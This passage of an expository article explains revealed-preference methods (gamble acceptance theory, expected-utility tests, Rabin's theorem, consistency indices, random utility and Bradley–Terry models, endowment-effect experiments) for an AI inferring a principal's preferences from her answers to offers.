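The certificate counts her rejection of (−3, +6) as willingness to make the reverse trade, (+3, −6). This is correct when exchange rates are fixed, because the reverse of a trade with negative value then has positive value, whatever she holds.

Without fixed exchange rates, refusing a trade does not imply willingness to make the reverse trade. Suppose someone has the utility function ab, where a is her number of apples and b her number of loaves. At (4, 4) her utility is 16. She will refuse to give an apple for a loaf, since (3, 5) has a utility of 15, and she will also refuse to give a loaf for an apple, since (5, 3) has the same utility. From her refusal of (3, 5), an AI can infer only that she would give a loaf for an apple if she already held (3, 5), not that she would do so now.

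For the same reason, the 11 trades in the table would not work as a money pump on the principal with utility a^0.4 b^0.6. After one accepted trade she holds (2, 7). A second would leave her with ten loaves, no apples and a utility of 0, so she would refuse.

### Accepting and rejecting gambles

*Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012) gives a general theory of such answers, in which rejecting something need not mean accepting its reverse. It deals with gambles, whose gain or loss depends on an uncertain outcome. For a coin toss, the gamble (−1, 2) means losing 1 on heads and winning 2 on tails. The mathematics is the same as for trades, with payoffs on heads and tails in place of apples and loaves, and the probabilities of heads and tails in place of p and q. The theory measures payoffs in units of utility, so a second unit is always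 worth as much as the first.

A person accepts a gamble when she commits herself to taking whatever it pays, and rejects it when she states that accepting it would be unreasonable. She can also leave it unresolved. The theory's basic requirement, called "no confusion", is that she must not both accept and reject the same gamble.

On its own, this would catch only someone who both accepted and rejected the same gamble. It catches more because accepting some gambles commits her to accepting others. If she accepts a gamble, she must accept any positive multiple of it, and if she accepts two gambles, she must accept their sum. The tester can also assume that she accepts every gamble that can never lose, which Quaeghebeur and colleagues find intuitively appealing. A finite list of answers then passes if no rejected gamble equals a sum of positive multiples of accepted ones. A computer can check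 this with one linear program for each rejected gamble.

If we treat the principal's two trades as gambles, she fails this test even without a reversal. Multiplying the trade she accepted, (−2, +3), by one and a half gives (−3, +4.5), and adding 1.5 loaves gives (−3, +6), the trade she rejected. The assumption about multiples fails for her because the third apple matters more to her than the first two did.

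The rules can also determine her answer to a gamble she hasn't been asked about. Suppose she accepts (−1, 2) and rejects (−2, 3). If she then accepted (−1, 1), she would also have to accept its sum with (−1, 2), which is the (−2, 3) she rejected. She therefore has to reject (−1, 1) to avoid confusion. Quaeghebeur and colleagues say such a gamble is in limbo until she rejects it.

In their example, a cautious person refuses any gamble whose largest win is less than twice its largest loss, so she rejects both (−1, 1) and its reverse, (1, −1), without being confused. If both gambles are strictly bad for her, no single probability of heads can explain both rejections, because (−1, 1) is bad only if heads is more likely than tails, and (1, −1) only if tails is more likely than heads. Their test therefore lets each rejected gamble have its own line separating it from the accepted gambles, instead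 of requiring one line for all the rejected gambles.

This amounts to replacing a single probability with a range. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, give the example of Alice, who accepts (−0.1, 1) and (1, −0.1). These answers fit any probability of heads between 1/11 and 10/11. If she also accepts (−1, 1) and (1, −1), only a probability of one half fits, and every rejection then does imply accepting the reverse. She must now avoid (−2, 0.5), because she already accepts (1.5, −1) and the two together lose 0.5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

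Money is not measured in units of utility, which limits how far the theory applies to real bets. A person who turns down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1,100 may be sure the coin is fair but mind losing $1,000 more than she would enjoy winning $1,100. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) replaces the linear scale with a more general one. Expected utility theory instead lets the utility of money be any increasing function of the amount. Testing it is simplest when the probabilities are known.

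### Bets with known probabilities

In expected utility theory, the value of a bet is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities are known, only the utilities are unknown. Polisson, Quah and Renou explain in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (2017) that each answer to an offer is then a linear inequality in these utilities. The test is a linear program that looks for utilities that satisfy all the inequalities and are higher for larger prizes.

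Suppose the principal holds $50 and rejects a trade for a 60% chance of $100. Another day, she holds a 25% chance of $50 and accepts a trade for a 14% chance of $100. Each bet pays nothing otherwise. In expected utility theory, we can choose the zero and the unit of the utility scale, so let $0 have utility 0, $100 have utility 1, and $50 have utility u.

- Her rejection means that u ≥ 0.6.
- Her acceptance means that 0.14 ≥ 0.25u, so u ≤ 0.56.

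No value of u satisfies both. Her answers do fit some utility function over bets, because the two offers have no bet in common. The answers conflict only under expected utility theory, which uses the same u in both comparisons. The French economist Maurice Allais made choices like these famous in the 1950s. Many people who prefer a sure prize to a larger prize that is likely but not certain switch to the larger one when both become unlikely.

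This failure also has a certificate. Suppose the AI will carry out only one of her answers, with a 20% chance of choosing the one about the sure $50 and an 80% chance of choosing the one about the tickets.

| | Chance of $100 | Chance of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices | 11.2% | 20% |
| The options she passed up | 12% | 20% |

By reversing both answers, she could have had a better chance of $100 and the same chance of $50. The *Online Appendix to Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, by Polisson and colleagues, gives the general condition, which Peter Fishburn proved in 1975. A list of choices between bets fits expected utility exactly when no weighted mixture of the chosen bets, with at least one strict preference among them, equals the mixture of the rejected bets with the same weights. The list includes the tester's assumption that a larger prize is better, so the choices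 also fail if the mixture of chosen bets is worse than the mixture of rejected bets, as in the table.

The condition follows from the independence axiom, the central assumption of expected utility theory. If a person prefers bet A to bet B, the axiom requires her to prefer a coin flip between A and any third bet C to a coin flip between B and C.

Polisson and colleagues point out that yes-or-no answers are easier to test for expected utility than purchases are. A single choice from a budget compares the chosen bundle with infinitely many others, so they had to prove that checking a finite grid of bundles is enough. They applied their method to three experiments in which people divided money between two assets. Around half of those who came reasonably close to satisfying GARP also came that close to fitting expected utility. An AI should therefore test whether someone's answers fit expected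 utility before using it to predict more of them.

### When the AI does not know her beliefs

Most real bets come without agreed probabilities. Echenique describes the usual approach, which treats a person's probabilities as part of the preferences that the tester is trying to recover. Each inequality then contains products of two unknowns, a probability and a utility.

Suppose she holds a ticket with a 20% chance of $100 and refuses to swap it for one that pays $50 if it rains tomorrow. If r is the probability she gives to rain and u is her utility from $50, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, her answer means that ru ≤ 0.2. She might think rain is very likely but care little for $50, with r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, or think rain is unlikely but value $50 almost as much as $100, with r = 0.2 and u = 0.9. The average of these two solutions, r = u = 0.55, is not a solution,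 because 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.3. In a linear program, the average of two solutions is always a solution, and fast methods depend on this. Polisson and colleagues note that an algorithm can still settle problems like this one in a finite number of steps, but such problems are harder than linear programs.

The AI can often avoid the difficulty by choosing its offers well. If every ticket pays either $100 or nothing, the utility of $50 doesn't affect her answers. Whether she prefers $100 if it rains to a 30% chance of $100 depends only on whether she thinks the probability of rain is above 30%. Once the AI has narrowed down her probabilities in this way, it can ask about other prizes and use a linear program again to test her answers.

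### Rabin's theorem about rejected bets

Many people turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Under expected utility theory, the standard explanation is that their utility function for wealth is concave, so losing $10 matters more to them than gaining $11. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation has absurd consequences. If someone's utility function for wealth is concave and she would reject this bet however rich she was, she must also reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount.

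Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, give a simpler proof and lower the $100 to $88. The argument runs as follows:

1. Because she rejects the bet, the next $11 adds no more utility than the last $10 did.
2. Because her utility function is concave, the last $10 added at most 10/11 as much as the last $11. So each $11 is worth at most 10/11 of the $11 before it.
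3. Let r be the utility of the next $11. All the money she could ever gain is then worth at most r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), which equals 11r.
4. Going down, losing $11 costs her at least 1.1r, losing a second $11 costs at least 1.21r, and so on. Losing eight times $11, or $88, costs at least 12.5r.

A loss of $88 would therefore lower her utility by more than any gain could raise it. If an AI fitted a concave utility function for wealth to her refusals of small bets, it would turn down excellent investments on her behalf.

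The theorem assumes that she rejects the small bet at many levels of wealth, but not necessarily at all of them. Suppose she would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever she had $300,000 or less. Balter and colleagues calculate that she would then have to reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2.4 million if she had $290,000.

A rejection at a single level of wealth has no such consequence. Suppose each dollar below her present wealth is worth 1.2 units of utility and each dollar above it is worth 1. She rejects the small bet, because losing $10 lowers her utility by 12 and gaining $11 raises it by only 11, but she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,500. If she became $50 richer and her utility function stayed the same, she would accept the small bet, since both outcomes would lie above the kink at her original wealth. To reject it at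 every level of wealth, she would need a utility function whose kink moves to her current wealth whenever her wealth changes.

### Replies to Rabin

One reply is that nobody would reject the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common choice in economics, she rejects an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 only when she has less than $110. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, calculate how risk-averse someone must be to reject a bet over a given range of wealth, and compare this with measured risk aversion. They conclude that rejecting small bets is consistent with expected utility theory.

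Some direct evidence counts against this reply. In 2013 James Cox and colleagues asked 41 German students to choose between a sure amount and an even chance of getting €100 less or €110 more. Most took the sure amount at all six levels, from €3,000 to €110,000. A casino gave each student a small chance of playing for real money.

In an earlier reply, *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Cox and Sadiraj accept that Rabin's argument applies to a utility function defined on total wealth, but not to one defined on gains and losses. They construct a function of gains and losses with which a person would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, but accept an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412. They argue that Rabin refuted only one version of expected utility theory, because the independence axiom does not specify which kind of prize a utility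 function should measure.

However, if a person cares only about gains and losses, she may choose differently between the same final amounts when their description changes. An AI that recorded her total wealth as part of each bundle, as a consistency test requires, could then find contradictions in her answers.

Giving up expected utility does not automatically remove the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to many alternative theories. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, go further by taking into account the risks that a person already faces. They assume only that she prefers one bet to another if, for every level of wealth, it gives her a better chance of ending up above that level.

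If her wealth already fluctuates, adding a small favourable bet can improve her chances in this way. Mu and colleagues show that accepting an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 does so once her wealth has a standard deviation of about $200, provided that large losses are not too rare. They estimate that the value of $100,000 in an American share index fund has a daily standard deviation of $1,000. Yet in a survey of bank clients whose median wealth was above $10 million, 71% rejected a hypothetical bet to lose $500 or gain $550. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who reject such bets are probably judging them in isolation, which is called narrow framing.

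In *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (2020), Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues tested whether people reject the small bet because they dislike losses. They asked 77 students in Rotterdam to accept or reject an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11, and 88% rejected it. Adjusting the odds for the way each student weighted probabilities made almost no difference. They then described the same final amounts in two ways. When the description included a loss, 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% when it mentioned only gains.

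Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that this alone explains Rabin's paradox. The change of description shows that the reference point matters, but it shifted the answers by only 16 percentage points, and most students still chose the safe option when no loss was possible. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute this remaining caution to people underweighting the chance of the larger gain.

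They also chose the accept-or-reject format because earlier evidence suggested that it makes people most sensitive to losses. An AI that proposes bets one at a time uses the same format, so a principal's refusals may make her look more cautious than she would be if she saw each bet alongside the rest of her finances.

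## Measuring inconsistency and allowing for random error

An exact test fails a person for a single contradiction, which is too strict for anyone who answers many questions. The students in Castillo and colleagues' ultimatum game each gave 117 yes-or-no answers. If someone with consistent preferences presses the wrong button 2% of the time, the chance that all 117 of her answers are right is 0.98^117, or about 9%. She may pass more often because some slips cause no contradiction, but an exact test will still wrongly fail many people like her.

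Long lists of purchases cause the same difficulty, as in the 50-round investment experiment where only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used these people's choices to test whether utility theory still helps predict what such people do. They further trained Chronos-2, Amazon's general forecasting model, on simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP. Its error in predicting the real people's choices fell by 31% for the next round and by 17 to 18% over the next five to 15 rounds. The comparison was with the model before this training, so part of the gain may come from training on any data in which people spend a fixed budget at changing prices, whether or not they satisfy GARP. Even so, people who fail the exact test seem close enough to maximizing utility for the theory to be useful.

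### Five measures for purchases

The shopper who violated Samuelson's weak axiom bought (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 3) at prices (1, 2). Each time she paid 8 when the other bundle would have cost 7. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines four common measures of how serious such a violation is. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines a fifth, Varian's index.

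- The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget and have the violations disappear. If we cut both budgets from 8 to 7, the other bundle costs exactly the whole budget each time, so neither preference is strict and GARP holds. With any smaller cut, both preferences are strict. Her CCEI is therefore 7/8.
- Varian's index allows a different cut for each trip and then combines the cuts, for example by averaging them. If we cut the first budget to just below 7, the first trip no longer reveals a preference, and the second budget can stay at 8. The average cut is 1/16.
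- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that satisfy GARP together. Either purchase passes on its own, so her score is 1/2.
- The money pump index is the share of her spending that a trader could take from her. He buys (3, 2) for 7 at the second trip's prices and sells it to her for 8 at the first trip's. He also buys (2, 3) for 7 at the first trip's prices and sells it for 8 at the second's. He gains 2 from spending of 16, or 1/8. If there are several cycles, researchers usually average over them.
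- The minimum cost index is the cheapest way to break every forbidden cycle by ignoring some of the revealed preferences, as a share of total spending. Ignoring a preference costs the difference in price between the two bundles, which is 1 here. Ignoring one is enough, so the index is 1/16.

Additional data affect the measures differently. Suppose she also makes 48 trips at prices (1, 1) and buys (4, 4) each time, spending 8 per trip. None of these purchases conflicts with any of her others.

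| Measure | 2 trips | 50 trips |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Varian's index (average cut) | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |
| Houtman–Maks index | 50% | 98% |
| Money pump index | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Minimum cost index | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |

The CCEI depends on her worst contradiction and the money pump index on her average one, so 48 consistent purchases don't change either. The other three measures also depend on how rare her contradictions are.

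Most researchers report the CCEI, mainly because it is easy to compute. A program tries a fraction, runs the GARP test, and then tries a higher or lower fraction depending on the result. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, note that the Varian and Houtman–Maks indices need much more computing. The average money pump does too. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, calculates that 25 purchases could form more than a trillion cycles of length ten, so he estimates the average by random sampling. For 396 American households that violated GARP, his estimates were close to the average over cycles of at most four purchases, so ignoring longer cycles had made little difference.

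Lanier and Quah prove that any such measure that changes smoothly with the data gives a perfect score to some people who fail GARP. The problem arises when a bundle costs exactly the whole budget. In their example, a shopper buys (4, 4) for 12 at prices (2, 1), when (2, 5) would have cost 9. At prices (1, 2) she buys (2, 5) for 12, exactly what (4, 4) would have cost. This violates GARP, but any cut to the second budget, however small, removes the violation, so her CCEI is a perfect 1. Her Houtman–Maks score is 50%, but it would have jumped to 100% if she had bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4) on the first trip, because she would then have passed GARP.

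An experiment can easily avoid the first fault for the CCEI. *Revealed Rationality* proves that someone who fails GARP has essentially no chance of a CCEI of exactly 1 if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Many researchers interpret a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that this is wrong. In his example (scaled up tenfold here), a shopper buys (4, 8) at prices (1/2, 1) and (10, 0) at prices (1, 1/2), paying 10 each time. At the other trip's prices, the first bundle would have cost 8 and the second 5. Her CCEI is 0.8, but if she had bought each bundle on the other trip, she would have paid 13 instead of 20 for the same goods, a saving of 35%.

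Polisson and Quah defend the index with a more careful reading, which Echenique also recommends. If her CCEI is 0.8, some utility function fits her purchases well enough that she could not have reached the same utility on any trip for much less than 80% of what she spent. Under any other well-behaved utility function, she could have saved 20%, or very nearly that, on at least one trip. The 20% therefore measures the waste on one bad trip, and she may have wasted nothing on the others.

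Echenique's second objection is that the CCEI can be a poor guide to who is more consistent. Suppose Alice and Bob each make ten trips. On nine of them, Alice spends 10% of her money on apples and 90% on bread, and on the tenth she does the reverse. Bob alternates between the same two patterns. At the prices Echenique chooses, both have a CCEI of 0.8, although Alice nearly always follows one set of preferences and Bob has no settled taste. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes them, since we need to discard only one of Alice's purchases but five of Bob's to make the rest consistent. In other examples, the person whose tastes change more from trip to trip has the higher CCEI. Echenique notes that this problem also affects Varian's index and the money pump index.

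A person's score also depends on the setting in which it is measured. Chen and colleagues invited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 investment choices, and compared their scores with those from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on all four indices the researchers used. Among 302 other customers, scores on experimental tasks about risk, sharing money and food were moderately correlated with one another. An AI that finds its principal consistent about investments therefore has little reason to expect the same about groceries.

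### Measuring contradictions in trade offers

A trade offer has no budget to shrink, so the CCEI does not apply directly. The nearest equivalent is to shrink the bundle she passed up, and conclude only that the bundle she chose is at least as good as, say, 99% of it.

This gives almost everyone a perfect score. Take the money pump from (4, 4) to (2, 7) to (1, 10) to (3.9, 3.9). The second trade now shows only that (1, 10) is at least as good as (1.98, 6.93), which is slightly worse than (2, 7), so it no longer links to the first trade. The same happens at any fraction below 1. Purchases avoid this problem because a budget contains every cheaper bundle, and a small cut to the budget still leaves most of them affordable.

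Money gives a better measure if the offers include it and a dollar is always worth the same to her, which is a reasonable assumption for small sums. Suppose she pays $2 to exchange A for B, $1 to exchange B for C, and $3 to exchange C for A. She has A again and is $6 poorer, an average loss of $2 per trade. The values of A, B and C cancel out around the loop, whatever they are, so she must have overpaid by $6 in total and by at least $2 on one of the trades. If her record contains several loops, the largest average loss per trade is the smallest error that could explain all her answers. In 1978, Richard Karp published a fast algorithm for finding this largest average.

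### Discarding the fewest answers

The Houtman–Maks index doesn't use prices, so it works for any yes-or-no answers. To compute it, we find the fewest answers to discard so that a utility function fits the rest. On the strict reading, this means deleting as few arrows as possible to remove every cycle. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which Karp proved NP-hard in 1972.

Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is still manageable for the number of questions a person will answer. With six bundles, a computer can try all 720 rankings and count the answers each one contradicts. Twenty bundles have more than two quintillion rankings, but a program can build the best one from the best rankings of smaller groups of bundles, and there are only about a million groups.

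The largest share of answers that fit a single ranking can make someone look more consistent than she is. Any answer that contradicts a ranking agrees with the reverse ranking, so one of the two contradicts at most half of her answers, and nobody can score below 50%. When the AI asks about every pair among six bundles, discarding four of the 15 answers is enough to make even the most contradictory set consistent, so the lowest possible score is 73%. A tester should compare the score with scores from simulated coin-flip answers, as when measuring a test's power.

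The method also does not always show which answers were mistakes. Suppose she chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. Discarding any one of these answers leaves a consistent ranking, but no pair is ordered the same way in all three rankings. When no single utility function is clearly the best fit, Lanier and Quah propose concluding that she prefers one bundle to another only if every function that fits well enough ranks it higher. Here that rule gives no conclusion about any pair, so the AI should ask her again.

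If there is a single status quo and the utility function is monotone, we can easily find the smallest set of answers to discard, for any number of offers. We first discard any answer that no monotone utility function could fit even on its own, such as rejecting a bundle that contains more than the status quo. Every remaining conflict is between one acceptance and one rejection. Suppose she holds (4, 4) and answers as follows.

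| She accepts | She rejects, although it contains more |
|---|---|
| (2, 7) | (3, 7), (3, 8) and (2, 9) |
| (6, 2) | (7, 3) |

We have to discard at least one answer from each of the four conflicts. Discarding the acceptance of (2, 7) resolves three of them, and discarding either answer in the second row resolves the fourth. One discard is not enough, because the two rows have no answer in common.

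Mathematicians call this a vertex cover problem on a bipartite graph, meaning a graph whose points fall into two groups with lines only between the groups. By König's theorem, the smallest number of answers that must be discarded equals the largest number of conflicts that can be chosen without using any answer twice. Fast algorithms find both the answers to discard and these conflicts. The method also works with Castillo and colleagues' weaker assumption, quasi-monotonicity, because each violation still involves one acceptance and one rejection.

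The tester must then decide how many discarded answers to allow. Someone with an independent 2% chance of error on each of 117 answers makes five errors or fewer about 97% of the time. Discarding all her errors would always leave consistent answers, so with a limit of five she passes at least that often. The tester should recalculate the test's power with the same limit, since allowing discards also makes it easier for random answers to pass.

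### Recovering preferences when the error rate is unknown

A limit of five depends on a guess about how often she errs. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, show how to estimate preferences without such a guess. In their model, a tester draws pairs of options at random, and the person is more likely than not to choose the option she prefers. The exact probability can differ from pair to pair, and the tester does not need to know it. The estimate is the preference relation that contradicts the fewest answers. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this estimate converges to her true preferences as the number of answers grows.

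If a person answers the same question 15 times, with an independent 20% chance of error each time, the majority of her answers will be wrong less than 0.5% of the time. The tester in the model never repeats a question exactly, but asking many questions about similar bundles has the same effect.

The tester has to limit which preferences are possible. Otherwise, some preference relation may fit every answer perfectly, including the mistakes, and give no information about other bundles. For bundles of goods, it is enough to assume that the person answering prefers more of every good and that her preferences meet a weak form of transitivity.

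The theorem guarantees success only in the long run, which can require a very large number of answers. When the options are lotteries over three prizes and her error rate stays at least a fixed distance from one half, the number of answers that Chambers and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the 16th power of the precision, so doubling the precision multiplies it by 65,536. Far fewer answers may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

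Ordinary trade offers also violate two of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires both options to vary, but successive offers often share a status quo. If (4, 4) is always one of the options, even unlimited answers will show only which bundles she prefers to (4, 4), not how she ranks two bundles that are both better. The theorem also requires her to choose the better option more often than not in every pair. If she usually turns down small improvements out of habit, more answers will only make the AI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

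### Preferences that change from one answer to the next

Her answers may also vary because her preferences vary. A random utility model assumes that each choice maximizes a utility function drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, use such a model for a population of shoppers with different tastes. The same model can describe one person whose tastes change from day to day.

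The model allows any single set of choices, but it limits how often some choices can occur. On the two budgets from the shopping trips, each with 8 to spend, a single monotone utility function can lead her to buy more of the expensive food than of the cheap one on either budget, but not on both. So if she buys more apples than loaves on 70% of trips when apples are expensive, she can buy more loaves than apples on at most 30% of trips when bread is expensive. If the two percentages add up to more than 100, no random utility model with monotone functions fits. Kitamura and Stoye extend this reasoning to many budgets and apply it to British household spending on up to five kinds of goods. The estimated choices did not quite fit any random utility model, but the discrepancy was small enough to be due to chance.

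For choices between pairs of options, the equivalent condition is the triangle inequality. Write P(x, y) for the probability that she chooses x over y. Then for any three options,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

Suppose a person's ranking can change from one choice to the next but is always consistent, and let P(x, y) be the probability that she ranks x above y. She ranks x above y and y above z at the same time with a probability of at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1. Whenever she does, she also ranks x above z, so P(x, z) must be at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* notes that with up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy these inequalities fit a mixture of consistent rankings. In that study, people chose 15 times between each pair among five items. As the title indicates, patients with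 damage to this part of the brain changed their minds but did not violate transitivity.

The two-thirds cycle among three options, which no reward function could fit, satisfies the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone would produce this cycle if she ranked the options 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 equally often, with a consistent ranking each time.

### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published what became the best-known evidence of cycles in people's preferences. He used five gambles.

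| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky displayed each chance as a shaded part of a circle, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbours, but the better chance when they compared A with E. He picked eight students who showed signs of doing this from the 18 in a preliminary session, and each of them then compared every pair 20 times. Several usually chose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E, but E over A.

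Tversky's criterion was weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a student chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, she also chooses x over z at least half the time. She can violate this even if her ranking is consistent on every occasion, because the ranking may change between occasions. Suppose she ranks the gambles A-B-C-D-E on a fifth of occasions, B-C-D-E-A on another fifth, and so on through the five rotations. Each rotation disagrees with only one of the choices A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E and E over A, so she makes each of them 80% of the time. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, although her preferences are not cyclic on any occasion.

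In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed data from Tversky and other experiments, and concluded that mixtures of consistent rankings could explain most participants' answers. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites their work as evidence that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce, and adds that cycles can appear when different motives affect different comparisons. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) comment on a brain study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, in a paper of the same name. They criticize its researchers for classifying people with an index that isn't based on a model of choice. They reclassify the participants with both the mixture model and weak stochastic transitivity, because the two describe variable preferences differently.

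However, the mixture model is easy to satisfy. Someone who flips a coin for every answer fits it, since 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is less than 1. With three options, two thirds of the possible combinations of probabilities fit. Regenwetter and colleagues' result therefore shows that the experiments do not prove people have cyclic preferences, but it is weaker evidence that their preferences are stable.

The distinction also does little to protect her when the trades are real. Suppose her ranking is equally likely to be 1-2-3, 2-3-1 or 3-1-2 each time she answers, and a trader offers her three trades that form a cycle, charging a negligible fee for each. She accepts all three with probability 8/27, or about 30%, and ends up with what she started with, minus the fees. An AI acting for her should therefore not trade every time she changes her mind, even if each answer is sincere.

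### What the Bradley–Terry model adds

GARP and the no-cycle condition concern which option she chooses. The Bradley–Terry model, which many AI developers use to learn rewards, also restricts how often she chooses it. Odds multiply under its formula, so if she chooses x over y with odds of 2 to 1 and y over z with odds of 3 to 1, she must choose x over z with odds of 6 to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 or 20 to 1 would be equally consistent with ranking x above y and y above z, but they would violate the model.

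The restriction comes from an assumption about errors. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out in *Recovering utility* that standard models of choice usually assume the random noise added to utility does not depend on which two options a person is comparing. Their method allows the noise to depend on the pair, as it often does.

For example, suppose she chooses (4, 4) over (2, 7) half the time, because on some days she wants apples and on others bread. She chooses (4.1, 4) over (4, 4) 99% of the time, because it has an extra tenth of an apple and the same amount of bread. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that she will choose (4.1, 4) over (2, 7) 99% of the time. But the extra tenth of an apple is unlikely to matter much on a day when she wants bread, so the true figure is probably close to 50%. A random utility model can represent this by having her rank (2, 7) above both of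 the other bundles on half of days and below both on the rest.

Stochastic versions of transitivity show how much stronger the Bradley–Terry assumption is. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between smells, defines three. The weak version is Tversky's criterion. If an animal chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, the moderate version requires it to choose x over z at least as often as the smaller of those two frequencies, and the strong version at least as often as the larger. The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong version. Suppose the principal in the example chooses (4.1, 4) over (2, 7) 51% of the time, because the extra apple occasionally decides her choice. She then satisfies the weak and moderate versions but not the strong one, which would require 99%.

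With its extra assumptions, the model gives differences in reward that seem to measure how strongly she prefers one option to another, but they come entirely from how often she contradicts herself. If she chooses x over y 99% of the time, the difference is log 99, or about 4.6. If she is tired and chooses x only 75% of the time, it falls to log 3, or about 1.1, although she may want x just as much. The same ambiguity affects rewards fitted to the judgments of paid annotators. If her answers never contradict a ranking, the fit keeps improving as the differences grow, so there is no best set of rewards unless the programmer adds a penalty for large ones. The size of the differences then depends on the penalty.

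## Ownership effects, indecision and preferences made up on the spot

If the principal makes random slips, asking her again will usually correct them. Asking again does not help if she contradicts herself in the same way every time. Suppose she owns a mug and refuses to swap it for a chocolate bar plus five cents. Another day she owns the chocolate bar instead, and refuses to swap it for the mug plus five cents. If she can rank any two bundles and prefers more money to less, this is a contradiction:

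U(mug) ≥ U(chocolate + 5¢) > U(chocolate) ≥ U(mug + 5¢) > U(mug).

Five cents may be too little for her to care about. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, studies people who will settle for an option unless another is better by more than some threshold. The two refusals fit this model if her threshold is worth at least five cents. The AI can check by raising the bonus. If she also refuses both trades with a bonus of $2, an amount few people would fail to notice, her threshold must average at least $2 across the two trades, since the values of the mug and the chocolate cancel out when we add the two refusals.

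### Experiments with mugs and chocolate

People do refuse trades in both directions. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 students a coffee mug each, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered each a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange. To accept, they only had to hold up a piece of paper marked "trade". Another 87 students received the chocolate first and could exchange it for a mug, and 55 simply chose between the two.

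| Students | Ended up with the mug |
|---|---|
| Started with the mug | 89% |
| Started with the chocolate | 10% |
| Started with neither | 56% |

This is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. Different students received the mug and the chocolate, so no student contradicted herself. But only 11% gave up the mug and 10% gave up the chocolate. If the two groups were alike, at least 79% of students would have kept whichever item they received.

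There was no bonus for trading, so a student who liked the two items equally could have kept either without contradiction. Knetsch's second experiment measured the effect in money. He gave 41 students two small chocolate bars and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell both. He gave 39 others two dollars and asked how many bars they would need in return. A randomly drawn card then set the terms of trade, so students could only lose by naming a false minimum. Owners valued a bar at $1.83 on average, and the others at $0.90. Someone with both valuations would refuse both to sell a bar for $1.50 and to buy one for $1.

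List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, repeated the mug and chocolate experiment in a real marketplace, as part of a study of nearly 500 people. Under prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give losses more weight. Inexperienced consumers behaved as this theory predicts, while those with intense market experience behaved largely as standard theory predicts and were more willing to part with what they owned. List interprets this difference as learning, though people who hate parting with things may also be less likely to become traders.

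Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, suggest that inexperienced people are unsure about trading itself, not about which good they want. They made some participants trade away their goods several times, and in a later test these participants no longer favoured what they owned. An AI could therefore run a few practice trades with a new principal before concluding anything from their refusals.

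### Three explanations that predict different answers

If she still refuses both trades after practice, there are at least three possible reasons.

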